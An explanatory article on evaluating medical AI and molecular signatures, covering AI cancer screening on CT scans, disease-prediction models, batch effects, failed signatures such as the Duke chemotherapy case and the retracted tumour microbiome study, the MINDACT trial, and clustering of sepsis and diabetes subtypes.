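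Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, told Wang that hundreds of people may have been needlessly frightened, called back and put through invasive tests. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, thought a well-trained radiologist should have seen some of the tumours in the 2023 study without help, but saw value in the tool where specialists are scarce. The FDA has named PANDA a "breakthrough device", which speeds up its review but is not an approval.

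By August 2026 the totals had risen to more than 240,000 scans and 84 cancers, 43 of them early, according to *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026). If both sets of figures are right, the hospital found one cancer per 7,500 scans up to the earlier report and about one per 1,000 in the scans added since. Neither article explains the change. The later total may include cancers that doctors already suspected, or the hospital's new early-detection clinic may have attracted patients at higher risk.

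夏 also mentions a Shanghai trial in which 90% of patients in the screened group were alive after a year, compared with 49% in the control group, but doesn't give its size or design. Survival after diagnosis is a misleading way to judge screening. If a scan finds a tumour ten months before it would have caused symptoms, the patient's recorded survival rises by ten months even if they die on the same day they would have anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, found no study showing that using AI on pancreatic scans led to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operations or longer lives.

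Two further studies should provide better evidence. One at Zhejiang University, listed by Clinical Trials Finder, plans to enrol 100,000 people and have doctors record in real time any findings from an upgraded PANDA that they might have missed. Another, with 5,000 participants, will finish in 2030, according to BiotechHunter's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT*. Separate research supports the idea that scans without dye contain detectable signs of the disease. *Can AI Enhance Non-Contrast and Contrast-Enhanced CT Detection of Pancreatic Cancer?* (Hall, 2026) describes a deep learning model whose sensitivity for tumours of 20 mm or less on such scans was nearly 45% higher than that of radiologists working alone.

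Other researchers have re-examined scans that experts had read as normal before the patient was diagnosed. The October review describes one network that picked out the future cancer patients with an AUROC of 0.91, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. At its specificity of 90%, however, screening 100,000 ordinary adults would produce about 10,000 false alarms and find about ten cancers, so such a model could be useful only in people already at high risk.

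### Looking for many diseases in one scan

PANDA looks for disease in one organ, while Percival, a model from the University of Pennsylvania, is meant to run in the background on any CT scan and report problems the scan wasn't ordered to find. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) says the developers trained Percival on about 400,000 scans from some 50,000 patients, and that the model found traces of chronic kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It also flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia more reliably than TotalSegmentator, but that is a weak comparison because TotalSegmentator is mainly for outlining organs. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and all the training patients came from one health system. The team has released the code and hopes to begin testing the model for clinical use in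 early 2027.

The PANDA group published a similar model, DAMO RADAR, in September 2026. It covers 146 abdominal conditions with an average AUROC of 0.91, since raised to 0.95, according to 夏. It needs scans taken with dye, so it isn't suitable for screening healthy people.

Checking for many diseases at once makes a false alarm more likely. If a model screened for 146 conditions with 99% specificity for each, and its errors were independent, a healthy person would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower. An average AUROC does not show how many healthy people would be sent for tests.

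### Predicting the next diagnosis

A health record may list decades of diagnoses from clinics that had no contact with each other. Some models process this list the way a language model processes a sentence. Each diagnosis, with the patient's age at the time, takes the place of a word, and the model learns to predict the next diagnosis from the earlier ones. Nobody has to label the data, because each prediction can be checked against the next diagnosis in the record.

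Delphi-2M, which its developers published in *Nature* in 2025, also predicts when the next diagnosis will come. It estimates a yearly rate $\lambda_d$ for every disease $d$, and treats the diseases as competing to appear first:

$$P(\text{next diagnosis is } d) = \frac{\lambda_d}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Suppose there were only three possible diagnoses, with yearly rates of 0.06 for high blood pressure, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.01 for a heart attack. The rates add up to 0.10, so the next diagnosis would come after ten years on average and would be high blood pressure 60% of the time. To look further ahead, the model randomly draws a diagnosis and a date using these rates, adds them to the record and repeats. Running many of these simulations gives an estimate of long-term risk.

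ALADYNOULLI (2026) starts from groups of diseases that tend to occur in the same people, which its developers call signatures. It gives each person a changing mixture of 21 signatures. In simplified form, the chance that person $i$ develops disease $d$ at age $t$ is

$$P_{id}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{21} \theta_{ik}(t)\,\phi_{kd}(t)$$

where $\theta$ is the weight of each signature in that person and $\phi$ is the chance of the disease under that signature. Someone with a weight of 0.6 on a signature that carries a 2% yearly chance of a heart attack, and 0.4 on one that carries 0.5%, has a 1.4% chance. Each disease gets its own probability, so one person can develop several in the same year. The weights also depend on inherited risk, which the model takes from 36 genetic scores, according to Topol, in *Sarah Urbut*, an interview with the lead researcher.

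Oncoformer (2026) concentrates on cancer and combines health records with chest X-rays.

| | Delphi-2M | ALADYNOULLI | Oncoformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | About 400,000 people in UK Biobank | 683,000 people in UK Biobank and two US cohorts | 3.67 million people in China |
| Predicts | More than 1,000 diseases, up to 20 years ahead | 348 diseases | Cancer, its stage, response to treatment and recurrence |
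| Test in other populations | 1.9 million people in Denmark | Compared signatures across the three cohorts | Several cohorts, including UK Biobank |
| AUROC | About 0.76 on average; about 0.67 in Denmark | 0.782 for breast cancer within a year | 0.956 for existing cancer; 0.869 up to a year before diagnosis |

Delphi-2M's figures come from comparing people of the same sex and similar age, so they leave out what age and sex alone would predict. Its accuracy was similar to that of existing scores for single diseases, though haemoglobin A1c alone predicted diabetes better. Its main advantage is therefore that one model replaces many scores and needs no new tests.

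ALADYNOULLI's improvement appears much larger for breast cancer. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, a standard questionnaire-based score. But doctors use the Gail model to estimate risk over five years or a lifetime, and a one-year test favours a model that uses recent entries in the record. A code for a breast lump, for example, may mean that a doctor is already investigating. The Gail model also doesn't use genetic scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the signatures, the genetics or the recent codes. Mass General Brigham, where some of the developers work, says the predictions were particularly strong when the model updated them with new information, but that could be due to either the signatures or the recent codes.

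Oncoformer's highest figure, 0.956, is for recognising cancer that patients already have. Predicting cancer up to a year ahead is harder and more useful, but some patients diagnosed within that year may already have been having tests for it. Cancer also becomes much more common with age, so a model given only a person's age would correctly rank many of the pairs of patients used to calculate an AUROC of 0.869.

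### When the data come from volunteers

These three models and the retinal study all used data from UK Biobank. Its participants joined between the ages of 40 and 69, and Poplin and colleagues describe them as relatively healthy. Fewer than 1% of the test group had a major cardiac event in the five years after their eye photographs. A model fitted to such people will usually underestimate risk for everyone else. Recalibration can correct this if the model's associations between diseases are right.

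Volunteering can also distort the associations. For example, a population might have 1,000 people in each of four groups: healthy non-smokers, ill non-smokers, healthy smokers and ill smokers. Smoking has no connection with the illness in this population. If 10% of the healthy non-smokers volunteer, along with 5% of the ill non-smokers, 5% of the healthy smokers and 1% of the ill smokers, the study recruits 100, 50, 50 and 10 people from those groups. A third of the recruited non-smokers are ill but only a sixth of the recruited smokers, so smoking appears to protect against the illness. An internal test won't reveal this error because its data come from the same group of volunteers.

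UK Biobank also leaves out anyone who died before they could join, and about 90% of the people in its part of the retinal study were White, so results from other populations are especially informative. Delphi-2M's Danish test used national records instead of volunteers. ALADYNOULLI's signatures were largely the same across its cohorts, with a median overlap of 80%. This agreement is reassuring because one of the US cohorts consists of hospital patients, who are selected differently from volunteers, though the other, All of Us, also recruits volunteers.

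### A diagnosis code is not the start of a disease

The date of a diagnosis is the day a doctor recorded it, which may be years after the disease began. A model trained to predict that date from diagnosis codes can rely partly on signs that doctors already suspected the disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* describes a model trained on the codes of about 6 million people in Denmark and 3 million US veterans. Its AUROC for pancreatic cancer within three years was 0.88, but 0.83 when the researchers excluded entries from the last three months before diagnosis. The codes also reflect how a country's doctors investigate and bill, not only how the cancer develops. When the researchers applied a model from one country to the other, the AUROC fell to 0.71, and they had to retrain the model.

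In the same review, models that predict pancreatic cancer from health records had an average AUROC of 0.785 and a PPV consistently below 1% in the general population. The simpler END-PAC score, which uses only age, weight change and blood sugar in people with newly diagnosed diabetes, may be as useful. It had an AUROC of 0.87 in the group used to develop it, and a prospective trial now uses it to choose whom to scan.

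END-PAC also shows why a good predictor need not be a cause. Pancreatic tumours can cause diabetes, so the diabetes may be an early effect of the cancer, in which case treating it would not remove the tumour. A sequence model captures only that the diabetes code tends to come before the cancer code.

Genetic data can help with this problem because people inherit their genes before any disease begins. ALADYNOULLI's signatures were associated with 151 places in the genome, including some linked to heart disease that studies of single traits had missed. The signatures also fit known biology. For example, people who inherit very high cholesterol scored higher on the cardiovascular signature. But a signature is a pattern of recorded diagnoses, which depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, and genes can influence that too. Laboratory work or a trial would be needed to show that changing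 what one of these genes does would prevent a disease.

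## Molecular signatures of cancer and other diseases

Many molecules in blood and tissue change as a disease develops, unlike inherited genes. Laboratories can measure thousands of them from one sample: the proteins in a drop of blood, the activity of nearly every gene in a tumour, or fragments of DNA that may have come from microbes. A molecular signature is a set of these measurements whose combined pattern is associated with a disease or with a patient's response to a drug.

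Such data usually have far more measurements than patients. One signature described below came from 12,558 gene readings on only 22 samples, so some readings would match the outcome by chance, like the random columns described earlier. Mistakes are also hard to notice, because nobody has an intuition about what a combination of 50 genes should predict. With a single marker, a doctor who knows that a high value is a bad sign will question a result that shows the opposite.

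### Batch effects

A batch effect is a difference between samples caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed them. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas* lists common causes in blood-protein studies, including differences in how staff collect and store samples, drift in the measuring machine, and variation between the chips that hold the samples.

Suppose a laboratory measures 400 proteins, none of them related to cancer, in 50 women with cancer and 50 healthy women. It runs the healthy women's samples on Monday and the cancer patients' samples on Tuesday. On Tuesday the machine reads each protein too high or too low by half the standard deviation between people. A model trained on these data learns the direction of each shift and adds up the readings accordingly. If the proteins vary independently, the average totals for the two groups differ by 400 × 0.5 = 200 standard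 deviations of a single protein, while the totals within each group have a standard deviation of only √400 = 20 in the same units.

| | Accuracy using one protein | Accuracy using all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women on Monday, women with cancer on Tuesday | 60% | Almost exactly 100% |
| Half of each group on each day | 50% | 50% |

Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the held-out women with cancer were also measured on Tuesday. Statistical correction would not help either. Let $d$ be 1 for a woman with cancer and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 for a sample run on Tuesday. A protein reading is then

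$$x = \alpha + \beta d + \gamma b + \text{noise}$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the disease and $\gamma$ the effect of the day. If $d$ and $b$ are equal for every woman, the data reveal only the sum $\beta + \gamma$, and no calculation can divide it between biology and the machine. The laboratory has to prevent this by mixing the samples before it runs them.

### A blood test for ovarian cancer

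In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of blood proteins could identify ovarian cancer. They used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by their ratio of mass to electric charge and produces a spectrum with thousands of peaks and troughs. A program then searched for a combination of points on the spectrum that distinguished women with cancer from healthy women. *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer* puts the reported sensitivity and specificity at about 100%, even for early-stage disease, and describes the media coverage as euphoric.

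The researchers put their spectra and later sets online, so others could check them. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, summarise what they found and answer the original team's objections. In one of the later sets, two points on the spectrum were enough to separate the groups perfectly. One was at a mass of 2.79, where the machine records mostly noise. This is far below the mass of even the lightest of the amino acids that make up proteins, which is about 75.

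Another group had seemed to confirm the test by showing that 18 points that perfectly separated women with cancer from healthy women in one data set did the same in new patients. But Baggerly and colleagues separated the new patients almost perfectly with 18 points chosen at random. A real sign of cancer should also differ in the same direction in both sets, but at 13 of the original 18 points, a protein that was higher in women with cancer in one set was higher in healthy women in the next.

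The clearest batch effect was in data from a newer, more precise machine. The laboratory had run all the healthy samples before all the cancer samples, and a breakdown had affected mainly the later samples. The original team replied that it had planned this order and had never said that these samples were mixed. Even so, an accuracy of 100% means little if the order of processing alone could produce it. The evidence against the 2002 data is weaker, though Baggerly and colleagues found that the laboratory had clearly not randomised some of those samples. They blamed the design of the experiments rather than the technology, and they did not show that blood contains no sign of ovarian cancer.

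By early 2004 the company Correlogic Systems was preparing to sell a version called OvaCheck. The company's chief executive, Peter Levine, was one of Petricoin's co-authors. The FDA's *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) cited reports that the company planned to distribute the test to two large commercial laboratories. Correlogic argued that the FDA should choose not to regulate the test. The Gray Sheet's *PMA Required For OvaCheck Software, FDA Tells Correlogic* reported that the agency insisted on premarket approval, its strictest form of review, and that the company planned to avoid this by analysing samples itself. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) lists OvaCheck as a test that never reached clinical use.

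### Drug signatures with reversed labels

Oncologists often can't tell in advance which chemotherapy will work. In 2006 Potti and colleagues at Duke University claimed that gene activity could predict it. They started with the NCI60, a panel of 60 lines of cancer cells grown in laboratories, whose response to every common chemotherapy drug is public. For each drug they did the following:

1. They chose the cell lines that were most sensitive to the drug and those that were most resistant.
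2. They found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups.
3. They fitted a model to those genes and applied it to patients' tumours.

They reported success with seven drugs. A later study by some of the same researchers suggested that using the signatures could have raised the response rate in a group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to repeat the Duke team's work so that their colleagues could use it. The published descriptions were too vague to follow, so they worked backwards from the results to find out what the team had done. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) calls this method "forensic bioinformatics".

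The Duke team had reported testing the doxorubicin signature on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. But the study that supplied the data had 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones, and the labels of the cell lines in the file turned out to be reversed. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and some were labelled sensitive in one place and resistant in another. After two published corrections, the new list still contained 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

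The gene list for cisplatin was off by one row, so each entry had the name of a neighbouring gene. After shifting the list back, Baggerly and Coombes could reproduce 41 of its 45 entries. The Duke team had singled out the other four as evidence that the signature made biological sense, because they were linked to DNA repair. The team's own software did not select these four genes, and the chips used in the experiment could not measure two of them.

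Other signatures had different faults. An image published as the pattern for temozolomide was identical to the one for cisplatin. Cyclophosphamide does not affect cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form, so a signature for it based on cell lines makes little sense. The signature's reported AUROC in patients was 0.943, but Baggerly and Coombes got only 0.348, worse than guessing. The breast cancer study also had a complete batch effect, since the laboratory processed the samples from all the patients on one treatment before any from the other.

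The reversed labels were the most dangerous fault, because if a signature works but its labels are reversed, doctors will give the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source. Such errors are easy to make when a file records "sensitive" and "resistant" as 0 and 1. Even when Baggerly and Coombes followed the three steps without the errors, the predictions were no better than chance.

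By then, patients were receiving treatment based on the signatures. One trial used them to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin for people with advanced lung cancer, and the labels for pemetrexed were among those reversed. The Institute of Medicine examined three Duke trials, including one in early breast cancer. The National Academies, its parent body, record that Baggerly and Coombes first raised questions with the Duke researchers on November 8, 2006, so the trials continued for years after the first warning. Duke ended them in 2010, and *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in 2011. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in publications, so some of the faults may have been deliberate. The National Academies also blame journal reviewers, regulators, and the university's systems for protecting patients and managing conflicts of interest.

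### Microbes in tumours

Some microbes cause cancer, such as the human papillomavirus in the cervix and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. In 2020 Poore and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Nature*, that 32 of 33 types of cancer had a distinctive mixture of microbes. They had searched 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from these cancers. Most of their models were 95–100% accurate, and some worked on blood, which suggested a new way to test for cancer.

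Some of the microbes were implausible, including species known only from the sea or extreme environments. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, traced them to two separate errors.

The first concerned the counting of microbial DNA. A sequencing machine produces millions of short pieces of DNA, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues discarded the reads that matched a standard human genome and compared the rest with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. But this filtering missed more than a million human reads in a typical sample. Many of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts that contained stray human DNA, and the database did not include the human genome, so software assigned leftover human reads to bacteria. In bladder cancers, the original analysis found an average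 of 560,000 reads of *Streptococcus* per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36. In one tumour, adding the human genome to a database of *Streptococcus* genomes cut the matches from 1,434,287 to 10,792.

The second error arose during normalisation, which adjusts raw counts to remove batch effects, here mainly differences between sequencing centres. This adjustment gave samples of some cancers distinctive values. None of the 79 adrenal cancer samples contained any reads from a virus called *Hepandensovirus*, and almost no other samples in the collection did either. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore identify 90% of the adrenal cancers from the normalised value for this virus, with very few false alarms. That value was the most important feature in one of the adrenal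 cancer models.

Normalisation can turn identical zeros into different numbers in more than one way. The first half of the method, called Voom, converts a count $r$ in a sample with $R$ reads in total into

$$\log_2\left(\frac{r + 0.5}{R + 1} \times 10^6\right)$$

A count of zero becomes −1 in a sample with a million reads and −3 in a sample with four million. If samples of one type of cancer tend to have more reads, their zeros will become lower values than those of other cancers. This can't fully explain the adrenal samples, since so many shared exactly the same value, and Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know which step went wrong. To test how much the error mattered, they took the normalised values for 66 kinds of microbe in 12,803 tumours, where every raw count was zero, and ran the original code on them. The models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%,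 and did at least as well as the published models for 14 of the 32 cancers. Splitting the tumours into training and test sets could not expose the error, because the normalisation had already altered both.

The original team defended its conclusion in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They made four main points:

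- The normalisation program never received the cancer types.
- Within a single sequencing centre, models built on raw counts did as well as models built on normalised ones and relied on similar microbes.
- Only about 1% of the genomes in the database contained human DNA, and the more complete human genome that the critics used did not exist in 2020.
- Cancer types still had different microbes after the team had cleaned the database and repeated the work, including with the critics' own method.

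The first point does not rule out leakage, because a program can infer the cancer type from anything that differs between cancers, such as the number of reads. The second is stronger evidence that normalisation was not the only source of the signal, but the raw counts consisted largely of human reads, which could also vary with the type of tumour. In the database, 1% of 60,000 genomes is about 600, and a huge number of human reads can match just a few contaminated genomes. The age of the tools affects how harshly to judge the researchers, not whether the counts were right. The repeated analysis is the strongest part of the defence, though samples of different cancers may also have picked up different contaminants during surgery and in the laboratory.

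*Nature* retracted the paper later in 2024, and *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* attributes the retraction to false positives and errors in the analysis. Before the retraction, more than a dozen other studies had used the retracted paper's data. In one of them, a model of breast cancer survival included *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in hot vents on the sea floor.

Tumours may still contain microbes even though this dataset failed. *The new microbiome on the block* concludes that decades of experiments support the presence of microbes in at least a few tumour types, although computer analyses of sequencing data have given conflicting results. Research on tumour fungi also continues. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* builds on a later study by Poore's group. The group says it has dealt with the criticisms.

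### A 70-gene test for breast cancer

After surgery for early breast cancer, many women have chemotherapy to kill any cancer cells that have already spread. Most would not have relapsed without it, so they suffer the side effects for no benefit. MammaPrint, sold by the Dutch company Agendia, measures the activity of 70 genes in the tumour and classifies the risk of spread as low or high.

Researchers first validated a gene signature for breast cancer in 295 patients, according to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*. *A breast cancer gene signature for indolent disease* describes a study of women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and who had no drug treatment after surgery. Ten years later, 92% of the low-risk group were alive, compared with 59.5% of the high-risk group. This established that the signature predicts survival, but not that a woman can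 safely use it to choose her treatment.

The MINDACT trial tested this in 6,693 women, who enrolled at 112 hospitals in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011. Researchers estimated each woman's genomic risk from the 70 genes and her clinical risk from facts such as the tumour's size and grade. Whether she had chemotherapy depended on both assessments. Women with hormone-sensitive tumours were also due to have hormone-blocking treatment.

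| Clinical risk | Genomic risk | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No |
| High | High | Yes |
| High | Low | Decided at random: 749 women assigned to have it, 748 not to |
| Low | High | Decided at random |

This design focuses on women for whom the test could change the decision. The most important group had high clinical but low genomic risk, and doctors would normally have given them chemotherapy. The researchers decided in advance that the trial would succeed if, among the women in this group who skipped chemotherapy, the share alive after five years without distant spread was reliably above 92%. *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* reported the first results in 2016. The share was 94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92.5% to 96.2%, so the trial met its target.

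*70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer follow-up of the women. One of the researchers works for Agendia, though the European Commission funded the study. The table gives the share of women with high clinical and low genomic risk who were alive without distant spread after eight years. The two age groups include only women whose tumours were hormone-sensitive and had no extra HER2, a protein that specific drugs target.

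| | Assigned to chemotherapy | Assigned to none | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,497 women | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 |
| 464 women aged 50 or under | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 (95% interval −0.5 to 10.4) |
| 894 women over 50 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 (95% interval −4.0 to 4.4) |

Overall, about 38 women would need chemotherapy for one more to be alive without distant spread after eight years. Many women would reasonably decline chemotherapy for a benefit this small. The trial's main analysis compared women who skipped chemotherapy with a fixed figure of 92% rather than with women who had it, so it showed that these women do well without chemotherapy but did not establish that chemotherapy wouldn't help them.

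*Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* calls the five-point benefit of chemotherapy in younger women significant, but its confidence interval includes zero. The benefits in the two age groups differ by 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could explain the difference. TAILORx, a trial of a different gene test, also found that skipping chemotherapy was safer for older women than for younger women, which makes the pattern more believable. Piccart and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may help younger women partly by shutting down their ovaries, in which case stronger hormone treatment might have the same effect. US guidelines do not recommend using the test in women aged 50 or under.

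*SEOM clinical guidelines in early stage breast cancer (2018)* points out that MINDACT also did not show that the 70 genes predict who will benefit from chemotherapy. A test can identify women at low risk of relapse without identifying those whose tumours respond to a drug. To show that the genes predict benefit, researchers would have to compare how much chemotherapy helps women with low and high genomic risk but the same clinical risk. In MINDACT, all the women with high risk on both assessments were due to have chemotherapy, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. According to *The Role of Nodes and Nodal Assessment in Diagnosis, Treatment and Prediction*, UK guidance did not recommend MammaPrint, because it was not cost-effective.

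### Why the breast cancer test survived

Researchers tested the same 70 genes in successive groups of patients, but the Duke signatures were not fixed. Their lists of sensitive and resistant cell lines changed between publications, and the team used three different formulas to combine predictions for several drugs, so it was unclear which model any "validation" had tested. Researchers have to lock a model's genes, formula and cut-off before a test on new patients can show how well it works.

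Testing on independent samples helped only when the laboratory also handled them properly. The ovarian test appeared to work in new patients because the machine's faults separated the groups there too. In MINDACT, the laboratory measured each tumour years before anyone knew whether the cancer would spread, so it could not have batched the women who later relapsed separately from the others, even by accident.

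Open data made it possible to find the errors in the failed claims. The ovarian spectra, the tumour sequences and the cell-line data behind the Duke signatures were all public. But the Duke team did not publish enough of its code and labels, so two statisticians needed years to reconstruct a few simple mistakes.

A trial is not a safeguard if it starts before the signature's accuracy has been established. In the Duke lung cancer trial, researchers chose patients' drugs using a signature whose accuracy was still disputed. MINDACT began after other studies had shown that the 70-gene signature predicted survival, and treatment was randomized only for patients whose signature result disagreed with the ordinary clinical assessment.

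## Splitting one disease into subtypes

The 70-gene test sorts tumours by whether the cancer spreads, an outcome doctors can later check. Clustering groups similar patients without using labels, so it has no such outcome to learn from. Researchers mostly use it on conditions that doctors define by symptoms rather than causes. If a drug helps one kind of patient and harms another, a trial that mixes the two may find no effect.

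### How clustering works

A popular method, k-means, is based on the distance between patients:

1. Researchers choose the measurements and put them on a common scale, usually by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. They choose the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres at random.
3. The algorithm assigns each patient to the nearest centre. The squared distance between patient $i$ and a centre $c$ is $\sum_j (x_{ij} - c_j)^2$, added up over all the measurements $j$.
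4. It moves each centre to the average of its patients, then repeats step 3 until nobody changes group.

The output is one group for every patient, plus the centres, which other researchers can use to classify new patients.

Latent class analysis uses probabilities instead of distances. It assumes that each patient belongs to a hidden class, that class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of all patients, and that each class has its own typical values. The probability of seeing patient $i$'s results is then

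$$p(x_i) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j p(x_{ij} \mid k)$$

The algorithm adjusts each class's share of patients and typical values to make the whole dataset as probable as possible. Each patient gets a probability of belonging to each class. Suppose one class contains 30% of patients and the other 70%, and a patient's results have a likelihood of 0.04 in the smaller class and 0.01 in the larger. The patient's probability of being in the smaller class is (0.3 × 0.04) / (0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 63%.

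Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. In latent class analysis, they often pick the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, $-2\ln L + p \ln n$, where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ the number of values the model had to estimate and $n$ the number of patients. The second term penalises extra classes. For k-means, they can use consensus clustering, which involves rerunning the algorithm on many random subsets and preferring a number for which the same pairs of patients are repeatedly grouped together. With either approach, researchers also judge whether the groups are large enough and make medical sense.

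### Four groups from one scale

Suppose patients' severity of illness is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and their risk of death rises steadily from 0% to 40%, so there are no natural groups. If k-means starts with centres at 10 and 30, it divides the patients at 20, halfway between them. The centres then move to the group averages, 10 and 60, which moves the boundary to 35. Repeating these steps moves the boundary to 42.5 and eventually to 50, where it settles. With four centres, k-means settles on four equal groups.

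| Group | Severity | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25 | 5% |
| 2 | 25–50 | 15% |
| 3 | 50–75 | 25% |
| 4 | 75–100 | 35% |

Mortality differs sevenfold between the first and last groups, and another large sample from the same population would produce the same four groups. Neither result shows that the boundaries are real. Patients with severities of 49 and 51 have nearly the same risk, 19.6% and 20.4%, but are placed in groups with average risks of 15% and 25%.

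Latent class analysis can produce a similar error. If it describes each class with a bell curve, it may use two classes to fit a single skewed measurement, such as a protein that is low in most people and very high in a few.

### What a subtype has to show

DeMerle and colleagues proposed that subtypes should be clinically relevant, biologically plausible, reproducible, responsive to treatment and "nonsynonymous", according to *Machine learning derivation of four computable 24-h pediatric sepsis phenotypes*. A nonsynonymous subtype does not just rename a grouping doctors already have. Four tests cover most of these criteria.

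- **Stability.** The groups should survive small changes to the sample. A common measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of patients who are in both versions of a group divided by the number who are in either. If two versions have 100 patients each and share 80, it is 80/120, or 0.67.
- **Recovery.** Researchers who repeat the clustering on patients elsewhere should find the same groups.
- **Advantage over a simple score.** The groups should predict something that age, a severity score or one blood test does not.
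- **Different response to treatment.** A drug's effect should differ between groups by more than chance.

The last test needs very large trials. With two groups of equal size, the difference between the drug's effects in the two groups has twice the standard error of its overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore requires about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself. If one group contains only 18% of patients, it requires nearly seven times as many.

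### Sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, applied consensus k-means to 20,189 cases from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. They used 29 variables, including age, vital signs and blood results from the first six hours. Four groups fitted best:

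- α (33% of cases), with the fewest abnormal results
- β (27%), older, with more chronic illness and kidney problems
- γ (27%), with more inflammation and lung problems
- δ (13%), with more liver problems and shock

Latent class analysis also favoured four groups, with similar characteristics. Clustering 43,086 later cases from the same hospitals gave similar groups, but this time only δ had a much higher death rate than the others. In the earlier patients, 5%, 13%, 24% and 40% of the α, β, γ and δ groups had died within 28 days. In the later patients, the figures were 9%, 11%, 9% and 29%.

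Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues repeated the method on 48,246 cases in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo (*Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, 2026). They grouped each city's patients twice, once using the Pennsylvania cluster centres and once by clustering the local data. Agreement between the two groupings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was between 0.32 and 0.40. If the four groups were equal in size, about half the patients would be put in the matching group, compared with a quarter by chance.

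Some of the mismatch may come from the data. Yoon and colleagues had to use a count of all neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, instead of a count of immature ones, and the Oslo data lacked three of the variables. In the original data, 12 of the 29 variables were missing for more than half the patients, so software had filled in many of the values the algorithm clustered. But a subtype that depends on such details would be hard to use in ordinary hospitals.

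The evidence on treatment is also weak. Seymour and colleagues sorted 4,737 patients from three completed trials into their groups, and the treatment's effect differed significantly between groups in only one trial. That trial, ProCESS, had found no benefit from an intensive early treatment protocol for septic shock. In the researchers' simulations of it, the protocol appeared harmful in more than 60% of runs when δ patients made up half the sample, and beneficial in 35% when α patients were the majority. The simulations drew repeatedly on the trial's own patients, so they would also magnify any chance differences between the groups. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* found no difference in long-term mortality between the four groups in a trial of high-dose selenium.

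In September 2026, Zha, Cui and colleagues used k-means clustering on 25 variables to derive another set of sepsis subtypes, in *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients*.

### Adult diabetes

Ahlqvist and colleagues (2018) studied 8,980 adults newly diagnosed with diabetes in southern Sweden. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* lists the six variables they used: age at diagnosis, body mass index, haemoglobin A1c, estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and an antibody that indicates an autoimmune attack on the pancreas. The researchers put everyone with the antibody in one group by rule, so k-means produced only the other four: severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes. The insulin-resistant group had a much higher risk of kidney disease.

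These groups have reappeared far more consistently than the sepsis groups. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*, a 2023 review, found 22 studies that identified the same four groups, and 12 that reproduced links with later health. However, most of the studies used the same few variables, and the worked example shows that k-means can divide a continuous population in the same way every time. When a Danish team added the duration of patients' diabetes, it found different groups.

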